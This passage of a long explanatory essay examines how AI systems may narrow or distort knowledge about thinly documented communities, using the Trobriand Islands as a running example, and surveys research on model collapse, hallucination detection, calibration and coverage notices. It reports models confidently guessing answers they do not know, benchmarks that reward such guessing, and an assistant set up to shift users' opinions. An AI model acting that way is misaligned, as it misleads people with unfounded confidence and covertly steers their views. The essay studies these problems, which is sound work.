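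Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve with fairly thick tails (a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom). Common ideas lie near the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people decide whether to pay for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from an AI, or do nothing. The AI's draws come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than 40 percent of the curve. Public knowledge is a smoothed curve built from the 100 most recent draws, and people earn more the closer their draw brings it to the true curve. They use earlier rounds to estimate what a draw will be worth.

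Peterson measures how far public knowledge, q, is from the truth, p, with the Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ ∫ (√p − √q)² dx)

The distance H is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI draws cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50 percent cheaper. The paper describes the last two results as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth, but the distances give about 4.4 for the second. For comparison, a public that knew the AI's part of the original curve perfectly, and nothing else, would have a distance of about 0.5.

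In Peterson's model, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and takes existing public knowledge for the full range of what there is to know, and the AI's limits narrow with it. Without this turnover, the tails still become thinner, but the loss doesn't get worse over time. Peterson suggests that newcomers may assume earlier people would have pursued an idea if it had been valuable. This is close to a false absence, since they treat a gap in what was passed on as evidence that nothing was there.

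The damage also depends on the other settings. It is minimal when the AI covers two standard deviations on each side, which leaves out only about 5 percent of the curve. People can also make up for a large discount if they quickly notice that full draws are worth more.

These numbers are not forecasts, because knowledge isn't a line with common ideas in the middle, and real models produce rare answers less often without excluding them completely. Peterson does give an example of nearly total exclusion. Two small models, both now very old, each produced 100 lists of twenty languages. Italian appeared 508 times and sign languages once, although sign languages have about 72 million users, slightly more than Italian has speakers.

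Peterson assumes that people profit from finding what others have missed, which looks too optimistic for barely observed communities. The student writing about the kula gets much the same mark for the textbook account as for a rarer one, and spends an evening less on it. Peterson also assumes that newcomers have to learn from whatever is available, as the grandchild in Port Moresby does when learning about the islands. That looks too pessimistic for Trobriand Islanders, at least for now. They know how they settle quarrels because they live there, so their own knowledge could stay as it was even if outsiders' knowledge of the islands narrowed a great deal.

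### Many models in place of one

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether collapse is slower when several different models learn from one another. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own part. They then had the copies generate new text, which they pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round. They repeated this ten times.

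After each round, the models' perplexity was measured on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average training penalty, so a perplexity of 20 means a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better. A single model trained on everything did best at the start but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly, because each model was trained on so little text, and then improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, a group of four did best. With larger models and more text, the best group size rose to 16.

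Hodel and West see this as a reason to support different kinds of models, including ones that serve minority communities and are trained on less common data. The experiment supports that only indirectly. Its models differed because each was trained on a different random part of one collection, whereas commercial models are trained on much the same pages, even if their answers have become somewhat more varied since 2022. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary English text, so a group of models could score well on it and still lose the only document about how Trobrianders settle quarrels. With 16 models, only one would be trained on that document in the first round, and the others would learn its contents only if that model happened to write about them.

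### Whether human text can prevent the loss

The usual reply to fears of collapse is that these experiments throw away nearly all the human text after the first round, and no developer would. Old pages stay on the web, and generated ones accumulate beside them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this matters. In a simple statistical model, the error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the last. If equal batches accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total (a half, a third, a quarter), and the error it adds shrinks with the square of that share. The total error then can't exceed

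1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times what it was with human data alone. This is a strong answer to the idea that chatbots in general will end up writing about jackrabbits. Hodel and West tried a weaker version, replacing 10 percent of the generated text with original text in every round. It helped, particularly when there was only one model, although groups of models still did better in the long run.

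Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the reply works less well for what they call low-resource communities, which have little text online or little money for data and computing. They discuss a 2025 paper in which Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing any collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed plenty of human data, but many communities and languages have very little.

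Jarvis and colleagues also expect generated text to make up a larger share in poorer places. The amount of text people write tends to follow money and education, while AI makes text cheap enough that the amount could follow population. Suppose every thousand people in a rich country have written 1,000 web pages, and every thousand in a poor country 10. If each thousand people now generate 100 pages, generated text will make up 9 percent of the total in the rich country and 91 percent in the poor one. Jarvis and colleagues call this plausible and don't claim to have measured it. They note that if generated text made up the same share everywhere, large languages might even suffer first.

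Their one experiment is preliminary. The researchers used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to generate sentences in several languages. When they mixed these with the originals, the languages became harder to tell apart by how predictable they were to the model. But GPT-2 was trained almost entirely on English, and the two languages that shifted most, Swedish and Polish, are not especially short of text.

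The stronger part of their case is arithmetic, and it also applies to communities whose record is in English. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' limit depends on batches of equal size. A barely observed community may have 50 human documents, one of which mentions the practice. If every generation of models adds 200 documents that leave it out, the practice falls from 2 percent of the record to 0.1 percent after five generations. A good search could still find the original document, but a model trained on the whole collection is much less likely to mention the practice.

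Filtering out generated text would probably prevent this for well-documented subjects, but it could still leave much of a small community's record generated. Suppose a filter removes 95 percent of generated pages and 1 percent of human ones. A country with 1,000,000 human pages and 500,000 generated ones would keep 990,000 and 25,000, so about 2.5 percent of the remaining pages would be generated. A small community with 100 human pages and 2,000 generated ones would keep 99 and 100, so about half of the remaining pages would be generated.

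This assumes that the filter makes equally few mistakes everywhere. Jarvis and colleagues worry that automatic detectors will remove unusual but authentic writing, as lists of banned words have done. A detector also doesn't identify where the information came from. If an islander writes about a feast and has a chatbot correct the English, the software may flag the page even though every fact in it is new. It will also pass a chatbot's account that a travel writer has reworded by hand.

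Developers can also apply a cruder filter that needs no detector, by using only text from before November 2022. For the Trobriands, this would keep Malinowski's work and everything else online by then and remove nearly all generated text, but it would also exclude every islander who started to publish after that date. Accumulation has a similar weakness, because it preserves the old record, including its mistakes and outsider framing, but adds nothing about how people live now. If a custom changes and nobody on the islands writes about it, both remedies leave the model with the old version.

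So the reply holds for most of the web, but where people write little new text, what is preserved is mainly what outsiders wrote long ago. Models can also restore older meanings of words that a group has tried to change, a tendency Jarvis and colleagues call "value-lock".

Some communities may respond by generating text about themselves, since a machine-written page in their language could seem better than none. Jarvis and colleagues think it may be better than none, but that it could also contaminate the data these communities most need. Dolezal and colleagues are more hopeful, and mention that such text could help people with limited English take part online and bring more information into small languages. The benefit probably depends on who checks the text, as the Greenlandic and Nawat editions suggest.

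### Writing with suggestions

A description can also reach people through the tools they write with. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha published an experiment with 118 people, about half from India and half from the United States. (This is a different Agarwal from the one who studied Google's summaries.) Participants wrote short English texts on subjects such as their favorite food and festival. In each country, half wrote unaided and half saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

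*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* reports that when Indians wrote with AI suggestions, their texts became more like Americans' in style and lost some cultural detail. The suggestions leaned toward American life, such as pizza when the topic was food and Christmas when it was festivals. Indians kept 25 percent of the suggestions and Americans 19 percent, but Indians had to change more of what they kept, so the tool saved them less time.

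This experiment is the most direct evidence that a model can change how people describe their own culture. The participants knew what they ate and celebrated, and their texts still changed. But the experiment was short, GPT-4o is old, and people writing in English for researchers may have had little reason to reject a convenient phrase. It doesn't show that anyone wrote differently a week later or thought differently about Diwali.

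An earlier experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, suggests that an assistant can change people's views as well as their wording. In it, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to favor one side. Those who used this assistant leaned toward its side in their writing and in a survey afterward. People probably hold firmer views about their own festivals than about social media, so the effect may be smaller for festivals.

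If an Indian writer publishes a text like these, it counts as an insider's account. A developer looking for writing by community members to correct a model's outsider framing would collect it, including whatever the model had contributed.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifications change the people they apply to. A quark is unaffected by being called a quark, but people can learn what others call them, and they may start to behave as the label leads everyone to expect or deliberately do the opposite. Once enough of them have changed, the old description no longer fits and experts revise it. The revised description then affects people in turn, a cycle Hacking called a looping effect.

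Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. Doctors diagnosed it very rarely before the 1970s. Then clinics, books and television programs spread a detailed picture of such patients, and many more patients came to fit it, often with far more personalities than in earlier reported cases. Hacking argued that the diagnosis had given unhappy people a new way to understand themselves, and that therapists and support groups treated them accordingly. He was not claiming that the patients were pretending.

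A generated description can affect the people it describes even if they never read it, because institutions can act on it. A tour operator who learns from a chatbot that a village is known for a masked dance may ask the villagers to perform it. If visitors pay to see the dance, the villagers may perform it more often and come to regard it as their main tradition.

Communities consulted written accounts of themselves before language models existed. In an essay in *Writing Culture*, Clifford describes a researcher in Gabon who interviewed a chief of the Mpongwe, a coastal people, about traditional religion. The researcher worked through a list of terms from a book that a Gabonese priest, Raponda-Walker, had compiled early in the twentieth century. The chief answered readily until one word puzzled him. He went inside, returned with the same book and kept it open on his lap for the rest of the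 interview.

The chief may have used the book sensibly, since it held words he could not otherwise have recovered and its author came from the country. But his use of it misled the researcher, because the interview looked like independent confirmation of the book when part of it came from the book.

No one seems to have shown that AI descriptions have this effect on a community. Showing it would require records of what people did and said before the descriptions reached them and some years afterward, preferably compared with records from similar villages that the descriptions hadn't reached. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment covers the start of the process, when people adopt the wording.

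A looping effect would also be hard to notice with the usual tests. Suppose ten villages have different ideas of how long a man may decently keep a kula necklace, and a chatbot gives only one. If teachers in all ten villages use its answer in class, the villages may slowly come to agree with it. A test that compares the chatbot's answer with what islanders say would then show the chatbot becoming more accurate, even though the model hadn't changed, because the variation it originally missed was gone.

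### Which links researchers have observed

The evidence for the return paths is uneven, as the table shows.

| Link | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People publish generated text, and crawlers copy it | Observed | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Machine text fills a small language's main reference site | Observed | *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* |
| Developers train commercial models on such text | Very likely, but they rarely disclose it | Its presence in Common Crawl |
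| Models get worse when they learn from model output | Observed in small models in experiments | Hodel and West |
| A small community's practices vanish from later models | Only modelled | The calculations above |
| Public knowledge narrows because AI is cheaper | Only modelled | Peterson |
| People adopt a model's wording about their own culture | Observed in one short experiment | Agarwal and colleagues |
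| Communities change to fit a model's description | Neither observed nor modelled | Looping with older descriptions |

Nobody has followed a single false description of a community through all of these steps. Researchers could try an approach like the one Aaron Snoswell and colleagues used in 2025 to trace a meaningless scientific phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy." They found its origin in scans of papers from the 1950s, where software had joined words from neighboring columns. A mistake in translating from Persian probably helped the phrase spread. It appeared in more than twenty published papers, and models from GPT-3 onward completed suitable text with it, while the older models that the researchers tested did not. Because no scientist had a reason to coin the phrase, each appearance was a clue to the text's origin.

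Invented customs could serve the same purpose if their names are unusual enough. "Abacaxi de Palhaço" (clown's pineapple), the nonexistent Afro-Brazilian toy from Silva's experiment, would be a good candidate. If the name appeared in a lesson plan, then in another company's chatbot and finally in a craft workshop in Bahia, researchers could trace its route. But Silva's report has already put the name online, so a later model might also learn of the toy from the report itself.

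## Measuring whether a model knows enough to describe a community

A chatbot can warn the student that its account of the kula rests on little evidence only if some part of the system can detect this. Researchers have developed several signals that might help, but most were meant to catch wrong answers rather than thinly sourced ones, and an answer can be correct even if it comes from a single book.

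### Counting and tracing the training text

The simplest signal is the number of training documents that mention a community by name, which a developer can find by searching the training text. Outsiders can do this only for models with public training data. Li and colleagues, for example, could compare 110 cultures because OLMo's training data is public. Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the training data for those models.

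Document counts can be too low or too high. A search for "Trobriand" misses texts that call the islands Kiriwina, after the largest one, while three hundred copies of one encyclopedia paragraph count as three hundred documents. A count also doesn't show who wrote the documents. To estimate that, a developer could draw 200 of them at random and pay someone who knows the islands to judge who wrote each one. If islanders had written 10 of the 200, their share of the whole would probably be between 3 and 9 percent. This would cost little, though many pages give no hint of their author.

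Tracing starts from an answer instead of a name. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, shows which parts of an OLMo model's answer appear word for word in the training text, and in which documents. If every distinctive phrase about the kula matched *Argonauts* or a summary of it, the student would have good reason to be cautious. But the tool misses anything the model has reworded and can't show what the answer left out. A match also doesn't prove that the model got the phrase from that document.

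### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can simply ask a model how confident it is, and the model will give a percentage. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

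*MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from many cultures, found that most models were badly overconfident. Answers they gave with more than 90 percent confidence were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2, 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. The paper calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but a 34-point gap seems too large for that description. If the benchmark favors questions that models find hard, as many benchmarks do, the gap will be smaller in ordinary use.

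Calibration also varies by region within one language. *RegioZH* (2026) gave GLM, a Chinese model, multiple-choice questions about regional varieties of Chinese and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. Calibration was worst for Singapore, with an error of 66 points. GLM's Brier score for Singapore, which adds up the squared gaps between its probabilities and the truth, was 1.35. Lower is better, and giving every option equal probability always scores below 1, so GLM would have scored better by doing that.

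Developers can reduce overconfidence by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the error for Singapore fell to 42 points. Accuracy stayed the same, because flattening doesn't change which answer is most probable. Choosing the right temperature for a region requires questions from that region with known answers. Singapore has plenty of people who could write them, but a small island community may not. Even a perfect correction might not help much, because a model that reports 40 percent confidence in every answer and is right 40 percent of the time has no calibration error, but a reader can't tell which answers to doubt.

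The amount of detail in an answer is a poor substitute for stated confidence. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested models on regional customs in India, and the models got about half of the questions right. The researchers examined 100 partly correct answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 explained too much, one explained too little and the rest did both. They suggest the model was elaborating on a general template of Indian culture. Readers tend to believe longer explanations more, so they could easily mistake this padding for local knowledge.

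### Asking again and comparing the answers

A model that is making something up will often give a different answer when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by having a model answer the same question ten times and using software to group answers that implied each other. The semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Wright and colleagues applied the same formula to claims, but in this test a high value is a sign that the model may be making up its answer.

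Suppose ten answers describe how Trobrianders settle a quarrel. Nine repeat a stereotype, that the chief decides, and one says that the families negotiate. (These answers are invented.) The entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the ten answers had instead given five different accounts, twice each, the entropy would be ln 5, about 1.61 nats. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares ways to detect false answers, divides the entropy by its maximum, here ln 10, to score how likely an answer is to be false. The stereotype would score 0.14 and the five accounts 0.70. *HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact, so the stereotype would be mistaken for knowledge.

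The five accounts might be guesses, or they might come from five villages that settle quarrels differently. In the second case, the method would flag the better-informed model and pass the less-informed one. Entropy measures how consistently a model answers, and a model can answer consistently because it learned the truth or because its training data repeated one visitor's mistake many times.

The sampling settings can also make a model look more certain than it is. If the model assigned the two accounts probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, a temperature of 0.5 would change them to 90 and 10 percent. The nine-to-one split in the example could therefore come from a model that had learned a good deal about the families' negotiations.

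Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and say that it isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data. It detects confabulations fairly well. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, it had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while simpler methods scored about 0.69 or 0.70.

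"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" includes a test that resembles describing a community with few written records. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but no extensive biography online, and the researchers checked 150 claims from them by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Comparing these answers revealed false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. The method could probably also catch an invented clan name or date, as long as the model invented a different one each time.

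Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, so a model that knew the answer looked uncertain. The same could happen if some answers said a feast takes place "after the yam harvest" and others said "in July."

Comparing a model's answers across languages also doesn't show whether it knows enough to describe a community. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Claude the same prompts in six languages. For one prompt, only the German answer gave a German crisis helpline number, so the model had clearly adapted to the country. But according to the paper, its method can't show whether such adaptation reflects the variety within a community or only the most common associations with it.

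### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well several methods detect repeated, or self-consistent, errors and errors that vary. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested four small models on two sets of trivia and science questions. The table shows the range of AUC scores.

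| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

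The result for semantic entropy is true almost by definition. An error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, so no correct answer can look more certain than it does. More importantly, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be ones that asking again cannot reveal.

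The classifiers did much better, but they had learned from questions of the same kind, with answers already marked right or wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the range for repeated errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. This range is probably the better guide to how the classifiers would do on a barely observed community, since few marked answers about it would exist to train them on.

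Adding a second model helped because the models usually didn't share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This seems more hopeful than the findings on shared errors between models, but the comparison strictly counted only mistakes that Llama made consistently, and Llama was a much larger model. Mistakes about the Trobriands may overlap more than mistakes in trivia, because the models have so few other texts to learn from.

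### Signals inside the model

Sampling ten answers for every question takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained a classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, which takes much less. But the classifier learned from agreement among answers, so it will probably also miss a stereotype that the model repeats across answers.

Other researchers have looked for internal signs that a model recognizes a name. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models the names of athletes, films, cities and songs. They found some internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that responded to names the models could recall facts about, and others that responded to names they couldn't. Changing the strength of these features could make a model decline a question or answer one it should have declined. In 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in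 Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name suppresses the model's default tendency to decline.

Such a feature gives a rough measure of how familiar a name is to the model before it writes anything. That would be useful, but a model can recognize a name and still know very little about the person or group it refers to. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model recognized the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy but, when asked for one of his papers, named a famous paper he hadn't written.

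The Trobriands could cause the same problem, since anthropology students learn the name. A feature might activate strongly on the name because of the kula, and the model might then answer a question about quarrels over gardens, which the record barely covers. The model might be more likely to decline the same question about an obscure neighboring island. If so, models would be more likely to invent descriptions of communities known for one thing than of communities that are hardly known at all.

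### Thin and one-sided search results

If a chatbot has search, the pages it finds are another signal of whether it knows enough. A system could check how many separate sources the pages come from, who wrote them, when, and in which languages. This check works with any model and can run when someone asks a question.

The number of results means little on its own, since a search engine can find twenty pages about almost anything. Suppose the first twenty results about the kula are twelve travel pages that share one description, six summaries of Malinowski, a museum's page based on its own collection and an essay by an islander. These pages have perhaps four independent origins, and only one comes from the islands. To detect this, the system would have to recognize reworded copies and identify who wrote each page, and software often fails at both.

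A short list of search results doesn't prove that there is little material on a community, because the search may reach only a small part of what people have written. The search engine may have missed a page in Kilivila or a long discussion on Facebook, and the results also depend on where the search is run.

### Estimating what remains unseen

None of these signals estimates how much is missing. Statisticians have a method for that, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It uses the things that have turned up only once:

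chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a researcher interviews islanders and records 100 mentions of customs (n = 100), and 40 customs come up only once (f₁ = 40). The chance that the next mention will be of a new custom is then about 40 percent, so the list's coverage is about 60 percent.

Any of the 100 mentions could have come last. The last mention would have been new only if its custom appeared nowhere else on the list, which is true of 40 of the 100.

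Wright and colleagues used a refined version that also counts the claims seen exactly twice, f₂:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

With 40 customs mentioned once and 10 mentioned twice, this also gives about 60 percent. They used it only to make their samples comparable, which is sound, but the number is easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 claims about Trobriand customs, and only 20 appear once. The estimated coverage is 98 percent, so about one in fifty of its further claims would be new. This measures how much of what the chatbot can say is already covered by its answers, so a chatbot that only repeated the same three sentences would soon reach 100 percent.

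Measuring coverage of the community requires observations from the community itself. Interviews would provide these, but only about what islanders think is worth telling an interviewer. Published documents are less suitable because they copy one another. Suppose the 100 mentions came from web pages instead, and a travel site then repeated, once each, 20 of the 40 customs that had appeared only once. This would add no new information, but there would now be 120 mentions and 20 customs seen once, so estimated coverage would rise from 60 to 83 percent.

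Comparing the interviews with the chatbot's answers would be more useful. If islanders mentioned customs 100 times in the interviews, and 30 of those mentions were of customs on the chatbot's list, the list would cover about 30 percent of what islanders bring up. That is closer to what a reader needs to know, but it requires a survey of the community, which is usually missing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply Turing's idea to training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts like birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. Customs partly follow patterns, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly. But a small community's record is full of arbitrary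 facts, such as which clan owns which garden, and most of them may appear in the training text once or not at all.

### Why models guess

A model that has never learned who owns a garden could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often don't because the usual tests penalize it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Under that rule, guessing raises a model's expected score even if it has only a 5 percent chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know," and the other gave only partial credit. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

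Post-training can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. Models trained to predict these ratings learn the same preference and pass it on to the language models they help train. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

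Their remedy is to change how the main benchmarks keep score. The instructions would state a confidence target, t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" would still score zero. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The penalty is given as two points in the paper, but its formula gives three.) A model with a 60 percent chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

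The rule works only if the model's confidence is roughly right. A model that is 90 percent sure of a cultural answer will give it, and if such answers are right 35 percent of the time, it will lose an average of 1.6 points on each. Training on those losses could teach it to abstain, but someone has to write the questions and mark the answers. A benchmark with no questions about small communities would teach a model little about when to abstain from answering them. Another model couldn't reliably mark the answers, since model judges miss many cultural errors.

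### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to measure how often they guess on factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, partially or not at all. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

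| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The settings differ, so the comparison between the companies isn't exact, but the gap is probably too large for the settings alone to explain.

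These rates are percentages of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, so its 11 percent rate applies to the other 42 percent, which means it answered about 5 percent of all the questions wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together with its 50 percent guessing rate, that implies about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. Claude therefore knew more, but its definite answers were less reliable. About 79 percent of them were right, compared with 93 percent of Gemini's.

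Newer models don't always guess less. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate also rose between Google's Argon and Carbon, although Carbon answered more questions correctly. A strong model can have a low rate, so guessing depends partly on developers' choices.

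The test covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities and social sciences, not communities. A model that declines an obscure question about contract law might still describe funerals in a village it knows little about, because it can easily put together a plausible account from other villages' funerals. The models in Eriksson and colleagues' norms study almost never declined to answer, though their instructions didn't invite them to. *MSQA* and *RegioZH* measure models' confidence on cultural questions, but no study seems to measure how often models rightly decline such questions in each region.

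The easier part of such a study would be to ask a model about ceremonies that researchers had invented for real villages, and count how often it described them. Any description would be a guess, so no expert would have to mark the answers. But a model might pass by recognizing that a ceremony's name was unfamiliar. It would be harder to test the model on real customs that nobody has written down, because only members of the community could say whether an answer was knowledge or a lucky guess.

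## Telling readers that coverage is partial

A student who asks a chatbot about the kula can't see that much of the answer goes back to one book from 1922. A short coverage notice next to the answer could show this. It would need to list how much material the system found, who wrote it and when, and any disagreements among members of the community.

The amount should be a count of independent origins, since twelve travel pages that share one description are really one source. Dates matter because many writers describe small societies in the present tense however old their notes are, a habit anthropologists call the ethnographic present. A model that learned from such books may describe a custom from 1916 as if it happened last week. For the kula, a notice might read:

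> This account is based on three independent sources, two by visiting anthropologists (1950s and 1980s) and one by an islander (2019). They agree about which way the necklaces travel, but not about how long a man may keep one.

(These sources are invented.)

A model could also make up the details in a notice about partial coverage. When it answers from training alone, it usually can't identify the documents behind the answer, so any count of them would be a guess. In that case, an honest notice would tell readers that the system looked nothing up. When the system has searched, ordinary software can fill in the number of pages, their dates and their languages from the search log. It is harder to judge who wrote each page and which pages copy each other.

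### No record, no such thing, and accounts that differ

Suppose the student asks whether people on Velamo, an invented island, hold a ceremony when they name a child. The chatbot answers:

> No. The people of Velamo have no naming ceremony.

If the system merely found nothing, the answer should have been something like this:

> I found no public record of a naming ceremony on Velamo. I searched only in English and found four pages about family life there, three of them by visitors and none newer than 1987. There may be a ceremony that nobody has described online.

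The flat "no" would be fair if people who should know had said so:

> Velamo has no naming ceremony, according to two islanders who wrote about their childhoods in 2015 and 2021. Parents choose a name and start using it.

And if the sources conflict, the reader should hear about both:

> Accounts differ. A teacher from the north coast writes that grandparents announce the name at a feast, while a nurse from the south coast writes that families there just start using it.

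Claiming that something doesn't exist requires a knowledgeable witness or a record complete enough that the thing would appear in it if it existed. Amazônia IA seems to have had neither when it wrote that not all Brazilian states have recognized Indigenous artists.

"Accounts differ" can also be misused. The teacher and the nurse may each be right about their own coast, so the model shouldn't pick whichever version is more common. But if an islander contradicts a cruise company, the company is probably wrong, and calling this a disagreement makes its claim seem more credible than it is.

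The word "public" in the first rewrite matters because some communities keep ceremonies private. A notice that Velamo has a secret naming ceremony would give away part of the secret. "No public record" is true whether the ceremony is private, undocumented or nonexistent.

### What hedges do to readers

The experiments on expressed uncertainty use topics such as trivia, medicine and gardening, so they are only a rough guide to how people would interpret a notice that coverage of the Trobriands is partial.

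Wording affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time and on those opening with "I'm pretty confident it's" 84 percent of the time. The figure for "I'm pretty sure it's" was only 52 percent, although most people would struggle to explain how it differs from "I'm pretty confident it's." All of the listed percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase.

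In a larger experiment on whether hedges make people more accurate, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up whatever they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like".

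| What people saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

The improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance, but the improvement from first-person hedges was statistically significant, even though the researchers had placed the hedges at random and they carried no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 percent, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it only from 92.2 to 89.2 percent.

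The people without AI answers did well because they could find the facts themselves. But someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about a small island may find only the pages the chatbot used.

Hedges should work better when they match the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tried this by opening answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low, and readers' confidence then matched the answers' accuracy more closely (UC Irvine, 2025). But on questions about these communities, a model's internal confidence can be high simply because its few sources repeat each other.

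### Percentages and labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a coverage notice in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a label for high or low confidence, while others saw a percentage (85% or 30%) or a row of source icons. One version followed the icons with a sentence such as "Not many sources list these same instructions" and advice to double-check.

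The effects were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The sentence about sources did not do detectably better or worse than the labels and percentages. Participants weren't very good at spotting errors. They rated wrong answers, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day, at 3.63 on average.

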